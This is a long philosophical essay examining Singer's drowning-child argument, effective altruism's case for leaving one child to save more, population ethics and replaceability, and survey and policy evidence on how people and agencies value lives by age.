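Singer's second premise requires Lisa to keep rescuing children until she has little left beyond what she needs for a healthy life. It also forbids her from ever rebuilding her savings, because each day's earnings could save more children. Timmerman thinks she is morally permitted, at least once in the next eighty years, to get to the bank in time to afford a trip to the theatre. If even one such trip is permissible, the premise is false, since a play is not nearly as important as a child's life. He is inclined to think that she must still rescue a great many children, and that we should donate as much as we would have to sacrifice in her place.

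Singer distrusts intuitions about particular cases, so he could dismiss this one. Timmerman answers that the pond case relies on the same kind of intuition. If we can't trust our judgment about Lisa, we can't trust our judgment about the toddler either, and Singer loses the example meant to persuade people who don't already share his theory. This is a fair reply to the argument from the pond, but Singer can still defend the second premise as plausible in its own right.

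### The suit that could save two

*Some reservations about Singer's child-in-the-pond argument* quotes a 2009 video in which Singer tells his audience that they can't compare a child's life to the cost of a pair of shoes, "no matter how expensive". But if a $5,000 donation can save a child abroad, selling a suit for $10,000 and donating the money could save two. Wading into the pond in the suit would ruin it, so it could no longer be sold to save them.

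Mogensen, in *Should you let one drown to save a greater number through donations?*, calls the claim that generates the problem the Equivalence Principle. It holds that our duty to save distant strangers by donating is as stringent as our duty to rescue the child in the pond. The argument for leaving the child then runs as follows:

1. Your duty to save each distant child is as strong as your duty to save the one in the pond.
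2. When you can't meet all of several equally strong duties to save lives, you should save the greater number.
3. You can either save the child in the pond or sell the suit and save two distant children.
4. So you should leave the child in the pond.

Timmerman's limit on sacrifice does not help here, because you lose the suit either way and are only choosing who benefits. Taurek would reject the second premise and toss a coin. But that gives the child an even chance of drowning while you watch, and most people would find the toss nearly as shocking as walking away.

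Singer's principle requires you to prevent something bad only if you can do so without sacrificing anything nearly as important. Suppose saving the child in the pond would ruin a suit that you really would have sold, donating the money to save two other children. Saving her would then mean sacrificing those two, so, oddly, the principle no longer requires it. It may not require the donation either, because one life is arguably nearly as important as two. But if the donation could save a thousand children, the sacrifice of one would be comparatively small, and the principle would require you to leave her.

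The chance to save more children with a donation can excuse leaving the drowning child only if the person would really donate. A man who walks past the pond to protect his suit saves nobody if he then keeps the suit, even if selling it and donating the money could have saved two lives.

The philosopher William MacAskill co-founded effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use their time and money where they will help others most. In a 2015 debate in London with the priest Giles Fraser, he applied this reasoning to a burning building. A child is in one room and a Picasso painting is in another, and you can save only one. Kamal Ahmed, the BBC's business editor, chaired the debate and later described the case in the BBC's *What’s the best way for Zuckerberg to give away his billions?* By Ahmed's account, MacAskill argued that it would be perfectly "good" to save the Picasso, sell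 it and spend the money on anti-malarial nets, which would save far more lives.

If the painting sold for $50 million, the nets would save about 10,000 people at $5,000 per life. In Ahmed's paraphrase, MacAskill claims that saving the painting would be good, which is weaker than claiming that you must save it. Elsewhere, MacAskill has presented effective altruism as a project that people can take up, without claiming how much they have to sacrifice. But the weaker claim is enough to shock people who think that leaving the child would be monstrous.

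Intelligence Squared's description of its debate *Effective Altruism* sets out Fraser's opposing view that attachments and loyalties are part of who we are. If you can either console a bereaved friend or spend those hours earning money for charity, kindness seems to require you to console the friend. Loyalty is a plausible limit on doing the most good, but it gives you no reason to save the child in the burning building, because she is as much a stranger to you as the people who would receive the nets.

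### Could uncertainty decide the case?

A rescuer at the pond can see that the child is drowning and that wading in will save her, while a donor relies on an estimate and may never learn whether the money helped. *Intelligence Sqared debates effective altruism* (2015) reports MacAskill's view that typical charities do a hundred times less good than the best ones. If your $10,000 went to a typical charity, it would save an expected 0.02 lives instead of two, and letting the child drown in order to make that donation would be indefensible.

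You might also be able to rescue the child and donate. Someone with $10,000 in the bank can wade in, ruin her $10,000 suit and donate her savings. She would save three children at a total cost of $20,000. She has to choose between the pond and the donation only if she could not reasonably bear to lose the second $10,000. Most people do not own a $10,000 suit, and an ordinary one would sell for far too little to save anyone, so in practice almost nobody who passes a pond has a good case for leaving the child.

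Uncertainty does not remove the problem in principle, because we can always raise the number of lives at stake to compensate. Even if preventing each death costs $50,000, selling the Picasso would save about 1,000 people. Mogensen's version already allows for some chance of failure, since it stipulates that the donation is *expected* to save at least two lives. If the donation is less likely to succeed, the suit only has to be worth more for the problem to arise.

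### Does it matter that you have met the child?

Theron Pummer argues in *The Rules of Rescue* (2023) that a stranger's distance makes no difference to the strength of your reason to save them, though it is natural to think you owe more to people you meet. Sinclair lays out the argument and then questions it in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*.

Pummer distinguishes between requiring reasons, which tend to make an act morally required, and permitting reasons, which can make it permissible not to do it. The child's danger gives you a requiring reason to wade in. If you had a severe allergy to water, that could give you a permitting reason to stay out. His argument has three main premises:

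1. People in life-threatening poverty give us requiring reasons to help them, just as the child in the pond does.
2. These reasons add up, so the reasons to save a larger group defeat the reasons to save a smaller group of other people.
3. Cost, autonomy and special connections can provide permitting reasons not to help, but they are not strong enough to remove a significant duty to give.

He concludes that many of us must spend at least 10 per cent of our time and money on helping others, and that anyone who gives exactly 10 per cent must give it where it will do the most good.

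To test the first premise, Pummer imagines a hiker who sees an emergency marked on a digital map. Behind a tall wall, a boulder is rolling towards a stranger. The hiker can save the stranger's life by paying a fee on her phone to move a bulldozer into the boulder's path. Pummer argues that if she must pay when the wall is ten feet away, she must pay the same fee when it is a thousand miles away. He also thinks it makes no difference whether other people could pay, or whether tapping the map opens a live video of the stranger screaming.

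If we have equally strong reasons to save nearby and distant strangers, and those reasons add up, then the reasons to save two children abroad outweigh the reason to save one in a pond. Pummer allows that the probability of success can matter, along with how the risks of failure are spread among the people you might save, so his premises don't settle every version of the case. But a donor who was sure to save two particular children abroad would apparently have to leave the child in the pond.

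Sinclair agrees with Pummer that distance and vividness make no moral difference in themselves, but he thinks they matter as evidence of whether the person who could help has engaged with the victim's plight. In one of his two examples, George, in New York, dials a wrong number and reaches Roman, a stranger in Massachusetts, who suffers a ruptured aneurysm during the call. George would do wrong if he hung up and didn't call an ambulance, although he is far away and can't see Roman. In the other example, you are cycling to work past a school and don't notice that a five-year-old has slipped through its faulty gate and is about to fall into a river. Your failure to save the child is not the same kind of wrong as walking past the child in the pond, even if you have spent years warning the authorities that an accident was inevitable.

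Sinclair explains the difference through what he calls recognition failure, falling below the minimum concern that we owe to another person. If you watch a child drown to keep your trousers clean, we can safely infer that you value her life too little, but we can't infer that from the cyclist's failure. Sinclair thinks most people who could donate are more like the cyclist. They know that children are dying, as the cyclist knew there would be an accident, but they aren't aware of any particular child's plight. So he doubts that Pummer's examples show that failing to donate is the same kind of wrong as leaving the child in the pond.

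One objection is that failing to pay attention can itself be wrong. A father who never checks on a toddler in the bath can't excuse himself by saying he didn't notice her slip under. Sinclair replies that we expect parents to watch their children, and that a similar duty to look out for every stranger would need a separate argument. He allows that failing to donate may be wrong in some other way. Still, his view seems to reward ignorance, because a rich man who reads about one dying girl may gain a duty that his neighbour avoids by skipping the article.

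Sinclair's account gives a simple reason to save the child in the pond, since you have engaged with her and not with the two abroad. But it works less well against someone who would leave her to save them. On his account, an agent can defeat the presumption of recognition failure by showing that she acted to prevent a much greater harm. A woman who leaves a child in a burning building to save 10,000 others seems able to show this. Her decision doesn't suggest that she places little value on the child's life, since she would have made the same decision if any of the 10,000 had been in the building instead.

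The idea that meeting someone creates a special duty faces another difficulty. Suppose one child is drowning in a pond beside you, and two are drowning in another pond a hundred metres away. You have time to reach only one pond, and you met the single child first. Most people would run to the two. Someone could reply that you have met all three because you can see them. The duty would then depend on whether you can see a child, and Pummer's live video example suggests that this should not matter much.

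A duty owed only to people we meet would also favour children who live near the rich. Few children in malarial villages will ever be in danger near somebody who owns a $10,000 suit. Verweij had a similar worry about defending the rule of rescue by appeal to solidarity.

### Is it the person who is bad, and not the act?

One of the three responses Mogensen considers is that leaving the child could be the right act and still reveal something terrible about the person who does it. On this view, we mistake our horror at the person for a judgment about the act. A person with normal sympathies could hardly work out the resale value of a suit beside a drowning toddler. Someone who did would probably be cold in other ways too, and we would have good reason to fear or avoid them.

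It would also make sense to encourage people to jump in without thinking. In real life that is almost always the right thing to do, and people who stopped to calculate would often get the answer wrong or find an excuse not to help. A person with the best character would therefore save the child, even in the very rare cases where doing so is wrong.

McMahan changed the two soldiers' motives to see whether the killings still seemed equally wrong, and the same test can be applied here. Suppose that a woman cries as she leaves the child, hates what she is doing, and sends the $10,000 that evening. She doesn't lack sympathy, so if leaving the child still seems wrong, the horror was not only about her character. Many people would surely judge her less harshly without accepting that she acted rightly. The reply also has the uncomfortable implication that someone who does save the child has a good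 heart but ought to have let the child drown.

### How Mogensen tries to keep both duties

In *The callousness objection*, Mogensen (2019) takes seriously the thought that leaving the child would be "morally horrendous". He also wants to maintain that our duty to donate to effective life-saving organisations is as strong as our duty to the child in the pond. He can't reconcile these views simply by dismissing the interests of people abroad. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Singer's paper helped convince him that we have very strong duties to help people in severe poverty. He was among the first to pledge a tenth of his income to effective charities, and he thinks we should normally save the greater number when each person faces a similar harm.

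Mogensen's third response uses the distinction between identified and statistical people. The child in the pond will certainly die unless you help her, but nobody knows which of the children who would receive your nets would die without them. He considers whether a recent theory of why this difference matters can reconcile the Equivalence Principle with a duty to save the child in the pond.

Frick's ex ante contractualism is one theory of this kind. It discounts each person's claim by the probability of the harm. In the invented calculation about bed nets, $10,000 protects 500 young children for two years and prevents two deaths, so each child's risk of dying falls by 2 in 500, or 0.4 percentage points. The girl in the pond will certainly die unless you save her, so her claim is 250 times as strong as any one of theirs. If you may not add their claims together, you should save her.

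The duty to donate can still be as strong as the duty to rescue, relative to what each child stands to lose, even though none of the 500 has much of a claim on your whole $10,000. Protecting one of them costs only $20. If you should give up $5,000 to save a child from certain death, then at the same rate you should give up $20 (5,000 ÷ 250) to spare a child a 1-in-250 risk of death. Doing this for all 500 children comes to $10,000. But although each child has a strong enough claim to $20, none has a claim that can compete with that of the girl in the pond, so you still may not leave her to drown.

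This is an elegant way to keep both judgments, but it depends on considering your sacrifices one child at a time. If you may object to the whole $10,000, your complaint could outweigh the claim of any child whose risk falls by only 0.4 per cent. Lisa's case suggests that people may sometimes object to their total sacrifice.

The theory also supports saving the girl only while the other children are statistical. Suppose a hospital abroad is treating two named children who will certainly die tonight unless you send $5,000 for each. Their claims are as strong as hers, and there are two of them. A contractualist who lets the second life break the tie must tell you to sell the suit rather than save her. Yet it seems callous to turn away from the pond, even when you know the other children's names. Anyone who shares that reaction needs another explanation for at least part of it.

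Another problem is that the theory never adds up small risks, so it implies that you should save the child in the burning building however many statistical lives the Picasso could save. Frick answered a similar difficulty by also giving some weight to the total loss of life. With 10,000 deaths at stake, that would probably bring back the conclusion Mogensen wants to avoid.

### Accepting the conclusion

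The remaining response is to accept that you should leave the child. Its defenders can point to the two children who would otherwise die. Their parents would grieve as much as the drowning child's, and it is bad luck for them that no rich stranger can see them. If all three children had to choose a rule before knowing who would be in the pond and who would catch malaria, each would have reason to prefer a rule of donating, which gives them a two-in-three chance of survival, to a rule of saving the child in the pond, which gives them one in three.

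Someone can accept leaving the child to save two others without accepting that it is permissible to kill one person to save two. When 80,000 Hours asked Mogensen why he rejects the view that only consequences matter, he described a surgeon who could kill a healthy man and use his organs to save five patients. The surgeon would violate the man's right not to be killed. The child in the pond may have a claim to your help, but you would not be killing her. If the two children abroad have equally strong claims to help, her claim alone cannot determine whom you should save.

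There are practical reasons to save her anyway. People feel safer when they can rely on strangers to help in an emergency, and someone who became known for leaving a child to drown might put many others off donating. These effects could easily lead to more deaths than donating the money from the suit would prevent. These reasons don't apply if nobody will ever find out, but few people think secrecy would make it acceptable to leave her.

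A compromise is to give the child in front of you extra weight without making her claim absolute. If her claim counts for ten times as much as a distant child's, you should save her rather than two others, or even nine. You should still take the $50 million Picasso, because it would save 10,000. To avoid that, you would have to give her more than 10,000 times the weight of a child abroad, but this would undermine Singer's original argument. If you had to give up as much as $1 million to save the child in the building, a claim 10,000 times weaker would require you to give up only $100 for a child abroad, which is far less than it costs to save one.

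## Does a death matter less if other people will be born?

The rescuer at the pond chooses among children who already exist, but public spending can also change how many people are born. Suppose a health service can afford only one of two treatments. One would save Grace, who is 20 and would then live to 80. The other is fertility treatment for a couple whose child would also live to 80. Saving Grace adds sixty good years to the world, while the fertility treatment adds eighty. The argument for choosing the fertility treatment is short:

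1. A death makes the world worse because the world then contains less good life.
2. A good year counts for the same whether it extends a life or belongs to a new one.
3. So a birth can make up for a death, and preventing a birth can lose as much as a death does.

The deprivation account does not imply the first premise, since it concerns only Grace's own loss, which a stranger's birth does not undo. But anyone who ranks outcomes by adding up life-years needs a reason to leave out the years of people not yet conceived. Health officials leave them out. According to The Economist, Britain's clinical guidelines justify publicly funded infertility treatment by its benefits for the mother and exclude the value of the child.

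Most people would save Grace, and not because of a difference in years. In *Are animals*, McMahan (2025) compares saving a 20-year-old who will live to 80 with causing someone to exist who will live to 60. Each adds sixty good years, but he finds it hard to believe that the reasons for doing each are equally strong.

### Replaceability

An individual is replaceable if creating another with a life at least as good can make up for killing it. Singer introduced the idea in *Practical Ethics* (1979) for animals that are not aware of themselves. If a farmer painlessly kills such an animal and raises another whose life is just as pleasant, the world contains no less pleasure than before. Singer later accepted that the same must hold for human beings at a similar mental level, including newborn babies, and critics vilified him for it.

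Singer tried to exempt persons from the view that a new life can make up for a death, because persons want to go on living. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart objected that if other people's desires can outweigh someone's desire to live, the desires of a newly created person should be able to outweigh it too. Singer answered that creating a desire and then satisfying it is like running up a debt and paying it off. Nobody makes himself thirsty just because there is plenty of water. McMahan replies that if this were true of all desires, satisfying them could never do more than cancel a debt, and no life would be worth living as far as desires are concerned.

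In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell defends utilitarianism against the charge that it treats people as containers for happiness. He agrees that it would not be good for someone to be struck down in their prime and replaced by a slightly happier substitute. He explains that death wrecks plans and projects already under way, while failing to create somebody does not. He adds that a good utilitarian values each person separately, so someone who can save only one of two poisoning victims should feel torn, not indifferent as she would be between a $20 bill and two tens.

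This improves the theory, but Grace is still replaceable. If her interrupted plans count for as much as thirty good years, saving her is worth 90, which is more than one birth (80) but less than two (160).

McMahan gives persons more protection. He concedes that enough new people could outweigh even our stronger reason to save an existing person, so he also relies on a constraint against killing, which forbids killing Grace to make room for others. The constraint is much less help to the health service, because funding the fertility treatment would not be killing her.

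### Greaves on population and the cost of a death

Campaigners who think the world has too many people want fewer births, but they do not call for less road safety. Greaves asks how both attitudes could be right. Official values for preventing a death include only the victim's loss, and she argues that the effects on everyone else may be just as large.

She divides the effects of a death into two groups. Some come from the absence of the victim's remaining years, including her own loss, the work she would have done, and the food, space and other resources she would have used. Others come from the transition, such as her family's grief, the collapse of their financial plans and her employer's cost of replacing her. There would have been no transition effects if she had never been born. The argument then runs as follows:

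1. Assume that the value of an outcome is the total of everyone's well-being. A life that affected nobody else would then add exactly what it was worth to the person living it.
2. Suppose that the population is at its best size, so that on average the existence of one person more or less makes no difference to the total.
3. The value of an average life to the person living it must then equal the net burden it places on others.
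4. When someone dies early, her loss and the relief to others cancel out, leaving only the transition effects.

In this invented example, the victim's remaining years would have been worth 60 to her, and the transition effects of her death leave other people worse off by 5.

| Population | Net burden of her remaining years on others | Overall cost of her death |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | 20 | 60 − 20 + 5 = 45 |
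| Best size | 60 | 60 − 60 + 5 = 5 |
| Too large | 63 | 60 − 63 + 5 = 2 |

She loses 60 in every row. If the burden were above 65, her death would make things better overall, but that would not make it permissible to kill her.

Greaves concludes that if the population is at or above its best size, the value of preventing a death is probably well below the official figures. She does not claim that the world is overpopulated, and she offers no figure of her own. The victim's loss can dominate only if the world has too few people, and she points out that it may. A theory that adds up well-being often implies that there are too few people when there intuitively seem to be too many, because it counts the good in the lives that a smaller population would leave out.

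She also considers critical-level utilitarianism, which Broome has cautiously endorsed. On this view, a new life improves the world only by the amount its well-being exceeds a fixed level. At the best population size, the loss from a death is then that level plus the transition effects. The level cannot be very high, because adding people whose lives are good but below it makes the world worse. She therefore expects her main point to hold.

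The fourth step is looser than the others. At the best population size, the benefits and burdens of an average whole life balance, but those of the years lost to a death may not. A 15-year-old has received years of care and schooling but has not yet done the work that would make up for them. Greaves uses this point to explain why a death at 15 might be worse overall than a death at birth. The same point means that her result holds at best for a typical death and could be badly wrong for the deaths of young people.

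### The intuition of neutrality

Greaves sets aside the children that a saved person may go on to have, but notes that they might dominate the calculation. Broome (2005) starts with them in *Should We Value Population?*. Many of the people saved by safer roads will have children, and their descendants' combined well-being will usually be far greater than their own. Yet Broome knew of no economist who had included it in a practical valuation of road safety.

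He attributes this to what he calls the intuition of neutrality. According to this intuition, improving an existing person's life is good, but adding a new person is neither good nor bad in itself, as long as her life falls somewhere in a wide range between bad and extremely good. A shortage of resources cannot be the explanation, because the people we work to keep alive use resources too.

If the intuition is true, the child of the fertility treatment doesn't count against Grace. But the intuition is hard to state consistently. Suppose "neutral" means that the world with an extra person is exactly as good as the world without her. Then a world where she lives happily to 60 and a world where she lives happily to 80 are each as good as the world without her, and so as good as each other. That can't be right, because the second is better for her and worse for nobody.

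So "neutral" has to mean that the two worlds are incommensurable (neither is better, and they are not equally good). Broome's objection to this version uses three worlds like those below. The numbers are invented, and all the years lived are good ones.

| World | Years the man lives | Years the woman lives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | Never exists |
| B | 80 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 60 |

B is not worse than A, because adding the woman is neutral. C is better than B, because she gains thirty years, he loses only twenty, and the two end up equal. So C is not worse than A. But C differs from A only in that the man dies twenty years earlier, which is bad, and the woman exists, which is supposed to be neutral, so C should be worse than A. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because adding the woman's life has cancelled out the badness of the man's early death.

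Broome expected global warming to kill tens of millions of people and to change the number of people who ever live by even more. If that change is greedily neutral, it can cancel out the badness of the deaths, and global warming is probably not bad overall. Broome finds this absurd, so he gives up the intuition that adding people is generally neutral. He concludes that adding a person is neutral at no more than one level of well-being, and that a birth above that level makes the world better.

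Discounting well-being, so that it counts for less the later it comes, would make descendants matter less. But with any discount rate high enough to help, the thousands who died in Caesar's Gallic Wars would count for far more than the millions who died in the Second World War.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that Broome confuses two meanings of "neutral". As Broome first states it, the intuition is only that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, and such an addition may well cancel harms. In the second sense, a neutral addition leaves the value of the world unchanged, so it could not cancel anything bad.

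Rabinowicz adds that Broome's own theory has much the same problem, because Broome thinks it is indeterminate where the single neutral level lies. In one of Rabinowicz's examples, two people's well-being falls from 30 and 40 to 3 each, while a hundred new people come to exist at 3. If the neutral level is 1, the total amount of well-being above that level rises from 68 to 204. If it is 3, the total falls from 64 to zero.

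Rabinowicz shows that the intuition can be consistent. But people wanted the intuition so they could value a rescue without counting births, and his version doesn't allow this.

### Nebel on early death and never existing

If nobody is worse off for never having existed, the couple's unconceived child has no complaint when the health service saves Grace. But a newborn who dies has missed nearly as much as someone who was never born, so it is puzzling that only the newborn suffers a loss. Nebel approaches this puzzle in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* with an example in which an asteroid may kill two people tomorrow, Ziggy, who is a zygote, and Addie, who is 20.

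If Addie and Ziggy would both otherwise live happily to 80, many people think the asteroid would be worse for Addie. If both would otherwise live in unrelieved misery to 80, the asteroid seems better for Ziggy, because it spares him twenty more years of suffering than it spares Addie. The time-relative interest account explains the first judgment but not the second, because it discounts Ziggy's future suffering too.

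Nebel explains this by saying that some things are good for us only on a condition. Being able to scratch your nose, for example, is good only if it itches. He calls such a good satisfied if your nose itches and you scratch it, frustrated if it itches and you can't, and cancelled if it never itches. Frustration is worse than cancellation, but satisfaction is not better than cancellation, so there is no reason to want an itch.

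He suggests that most of what makes life good works this way. Carrying out plans or exercising reason is good for someone only if she has the plans or the capacity to reason. Dying frustrates these goods for Addie, who has both, but mostly cancels them for Ziggy, who has neither. Never existing cancels every good, so it is no worse for a person than a happy life. A miserable life is worse than never existing because it is full of frustrated goods.

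One objection is that even happy lives contain some frustration, so they would then be worse than never existing in some ways and better in none. That seems to make it wrong to have children. Nebel denies that an option is worse overall whenever it is worse in one way and better in none. When some values are incommensurable, that rule can make option A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

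This blocks the objection, but Nebel admits he has not identified a complete theory that avoids it. Rabinowicz's theory, one candidate he mentions, would bring greediness back. Nebel's account also explains only what is good or bad for particular people, so someone could accept all of it and still think the world is better for containing the couple's child.

### Bostrom on the lives lost to delay

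In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) applies the same reasoning to the whole future. He argues that advanced technology could let enormous numbers of people live happily around other stars, and that every delay in reaching those stars means fewer people get to live. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each supported 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at once. Assuming they live for about a century, each second of delay loses more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) possible lives. If computers could run simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ possible lives a second.

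Even the smaller figure is over a thousand times the number of people alive today. If every life counts equally, a delay of one second would therefore matter more than the deaths of everyone now alive, as long as humanity still reached the stars.

Bostrom argues that someone who wants the greatest total well-being should put safety ahead of speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades would lose very little of the opportunity to settle them, while extinction would lose all of it. If the opportunity lasts a billion years, raising the chance of taking it by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now typically use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from failing to expand at all, though his paper used it for the loss from delay.

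He also considers the view that we should care only about people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. If none of them will live to benefit from space settlement, the main loss from sudden extinction is about forty years of life for each of the six billion people then alive. Extinction would then be a disaster on the scale of world poverty and disease, but would no longer outweigh everything else.

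But leaving out future people does not reliably make someone more cautious. Bostrom thought there was at least a 1 per cent chance that life-extending technology would let some people now alive share in the benefits, perhaps for billions of years. Someone who counts only existing people would then have a strong reason to want faster progress, because people who die of old age while waiting lose those benefits, just as they would in a catastrophe. She would have to weigh that against the risk of a catastrophe, whereas someone who counts everyone equally, including future people, should always choose safety.

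### What would justify saving Grace?

The simplest way to put Grace first is to leave the couple's child out of the calculation. In the National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011), Singer calls this the "prior existence" view. It counts only people who exist or will exist whatever we decide, which removes both replaceability and Bostrom's trillions. But it leaves out possible people who would be miserable as well as those who would be happy. As McMahan points out, it implies that a couple who know that any child they had would live in constant agony have no reason, for the child's sake, not to conceive.

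One could count the misery of possible people and ignore their happiness. This fits the common belief that it is wrong to create a miserable person but not wrong to decline to create a happy one. Some philosophers explain that belief by holding that such choices are wrong only if they harm someone. But Campbell (2026) points out in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* that their theories can forbid us to create people with good lives merely because those lives could have been better.

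A health service that treats persons as irreplaceable need not ignore anyone. It could count the child's eighty years but give much more weight to Grace's existing interest in living. Whether she takes priority then depends on how many births the money could pay for, unless the service refuses to add births together. This view also gives newborns much less protection. McMahan accepts that the reason to create a better-off child can override a newborn's weak interest in living in some cases when only one of them can live, particularly if the newborn has a condition that would make its life short or poor. Many people will find that harder to accept than choosing the fertility treatment.

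Someone who accepts the original argument would fund the fertility treatment and let Grace die. She must also see a successful campaign for larger families as competing with the ambulance service, and believe that the deaths of everyone now alive would matter very little compared with a small change in humanity's long-term prospects. *Puzzles for everyone* rightly notes that an unwelcome implication does not refute a view when every alternative has one too. But accepting this view means giving up the belief that saving someone's life is a different kind of achievement from adding a life, and that is hard to do while Grace is asking for treatment.

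To soften the conclusion, Broome suggests that a couple may have no duty to have a child even if doing so would make the world better, and that the same may be true of governments. The health service could then save Grace even though the fertility treatment would have the better result. It would still need to explain why it has a duty to add sixty years to her life but no duty to create someone who would live for eighty.

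## How much weight should ordinary intuitions about deaths carry?

Most people would save Grace, and most would pull the child out of the pond. Philosophers treat such reactions as evidence for or against a theory, though they have often consulted only themselves and their students. Social scientists have surveyed the public to find out which reactions are common, and some of their experiments suggest what causes them. The causes affect how much anyone should trust the reactions.

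### Whom would people save?

For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed more than 3,000 American households by telephone. They asked over a thousand of them to choose between two medical programmes when there was money for only one. One programme would save 200 people from diseases that kill 20-year-olds, and the other would save people from diseases that kill 60-year-olds. The researchers varied the number of 60-year-olds to find out when people changed their choice. The median respondent treated saving one 20-year-old as equal to saving about seven 60-year-olds. In other versions of the question, the number of 60-year-olds was eleven for one 30-year-old and seven for one 40-year-old.

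These ratios are much steeper than the ratios of remaining years. The researchers estimated that three 60-year-olds together have as many years left as one 20-year-old, and that two have about as many as one 40-year-old. Yet about 40 per cent of respondents would save 200 forty-year-olds rather than 6,000 sixty-year-olds, who would gain nearly sixteen times as many years in total. Older respondents answered much as younger ones did, so self-interest does not explain the result.

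Cropper and colleagues asked only about people aged 20 or older. Goodwin and Landy included children in *Valuing different human lives* (2014), and found that people put children before adults but often put older children before younger ones. In one of their dilemmas, described in the University of Pennsylvania magazine Omnia, a doctor has a single dose of an antiviral drug and three acutely ill patients, an infant, a 10-year-old and a 35-year-old. Most people would save the 10-year-old, and children aged nine to twelve had the highest priority overall. People who thought aloud about such choices said that others had invested more in older children, and that older children had closer relationships and understood death better. Further experiments showed that all three factors affected people's judgments, and that relationships explained most of the preference.

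People may put a 10-year-old ahead of an infant because the older child's death would hurt more of those around her. That reason is compatible with the infant losing more by dying, so the preference may not show public support for gradualism, even though it looks like it does.

The largest study of this kind is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide who dies when a self-driving car's brakes fail. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that it had collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, though the gap was smaller in a group of mostly Asian countries. Players spared a baby in a pushchair more often than any other character, which conflicts with Goodwin and Landy's finding. The players were volunteers, disproportionately young men, so the sample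 does not represent the public. The game also forced them to choose between characters. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people ask for a car that ignores characteristics such as age, support for that option was strong.

In *Who would you save?*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 253 children aged 5 to 10, and their mothers, which of two people to save or which to leave behind. The children favoured the younger person more strongly with age, and the mothers also favoured the young. But the strength of the preference depended on which question the researchers asked, although both describe the same choice.

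### What aid recipients think

People who live where malaria is common had seldom taken part in such research, so GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight to interview about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Ghana and Kenya (GiveWell, *Research on Moral Weights*, 2019). Interviewers asked, among other things, whether to save 300 children under five or 500 people aged 19 to 40. IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019) reports that respondents valued saving a child under five 1.1 to 1.9 times as much as saving somebody older, depending on the method.

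That puts the youngest children first, unlike Goodwin and Landy's results. But in a small earlier pilot, reported in IDinsight's *High Level Results Summary (2018)*, 43 per cent of a group of 148 gave the highest value to their own child at age 12, and only 7.5 per cent at an age under five. The 2019 survey was much larger and deserves more weight, though the reversal suggests that the answer depends on how researchers ask the question.

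The interviewers in 2019 also asked people to choose between saving children and giving $1,000 each to very poor families. Thirty-eight per cent always chose to save more children, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash, and 8 per cent always chose the cash.

GiveWell warns against relying heavily on the results. Only about 34 per cent of respondents could say whether a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than a risk of 2 in 1,000. One method of analysing the answers implied that the lives of people over 40 have negative value, which surely reflects the method more than the respondents' views.

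In all these surveys, people would rather save the young than the old. The results differ on whether an infant or an older child should come first, and on how much age should count.

### The discount for older people

American officials once tried a much milder preference for the young. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency was promoting the Clear Skies initiative, a plan to cut power plant pollution. Alongside its usual calculation, the agency offered one that valued preventing a death at $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million for people over 70. *E.P.A. Drops Age-Based Cost Studies* (Seelye and Tierney 2003) reported that critics called this the "senior death discount". Protesters at one public meeting wore stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*.

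The agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, gave way in May 2003. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* quotes her as saying, "EPA will not, I repeat, not, use an age-adjusted analysis". John Graham, who had complained to Congress of "statistical murder", by then ran the White House office that reviews regulations, and he told other agencies to drop the discount too.

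The protests did not show that the discount was wrong, but the evidence for it was poor. The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* traces the discount to a 1982 British survey and notes that Graham acknowledged recent data did not support it. Kniesner and Viscusi (2024), in *A Tale of the Tails*, add that British incomes, pensions and health insurance differ from American ones.

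Graham had also pointed out that some calculations valued each remaining year of life more highly for older people, at $273,000 compared with $172,000 for people under 65. Even at the higher rate, preventing the death of an older person with ten years left is worth about $2.7 million, less than the $6.9 million for a younger person with forty years left.

Economists who estimate the value of a statistical life from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs find another pattern. In Kniesner and Viscusi's figures, the value rises from $6.1 million at age 18 to $14.3 million at 46, then falls to $9.4 million at 62. This roughly follows earnings over a career, so it partly reflects what people can afford. Used as a moral ranking, these figures would count a 46-year-old's death more than twice as heavily as an 18-year-old's, which matches none of the surveys. Kniesner and Viscusi recommend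 using the same value for all ages in most cases.

Parents' willingness to pay for their children's safety gives different results again. In *Valuing Children's Fatality Risk Reductions*, Robinson and colleagues (2019) found that estimates of the value of reducing a child's risk of death ranged from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value for an adult, and most were above 1.5.

The most recent estimates value a single year of life at $600,000 to $800,000 if future years are discounted at 3 per cent a year, according to Viscusi's summary, reproduced in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (Solum, 2026). At $700,000 a year, ten extra years are worth about $6 million today and forty extra years about $16 million. The estimates are much lower without discounting, and they more than double at a rate of 10 per cent.

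Kniesner and Viscusi describe how a steeper discount for age returned in the agency's 2023 estimates of the damage from greenhouse gases. The agency valued each death at about $326,000 for every year the victim would have had left, which comes to $12.6 million at age 40 and $2.8 million at age 80. This 78 per cent reduction is more than twice the one that had provoked the protests.

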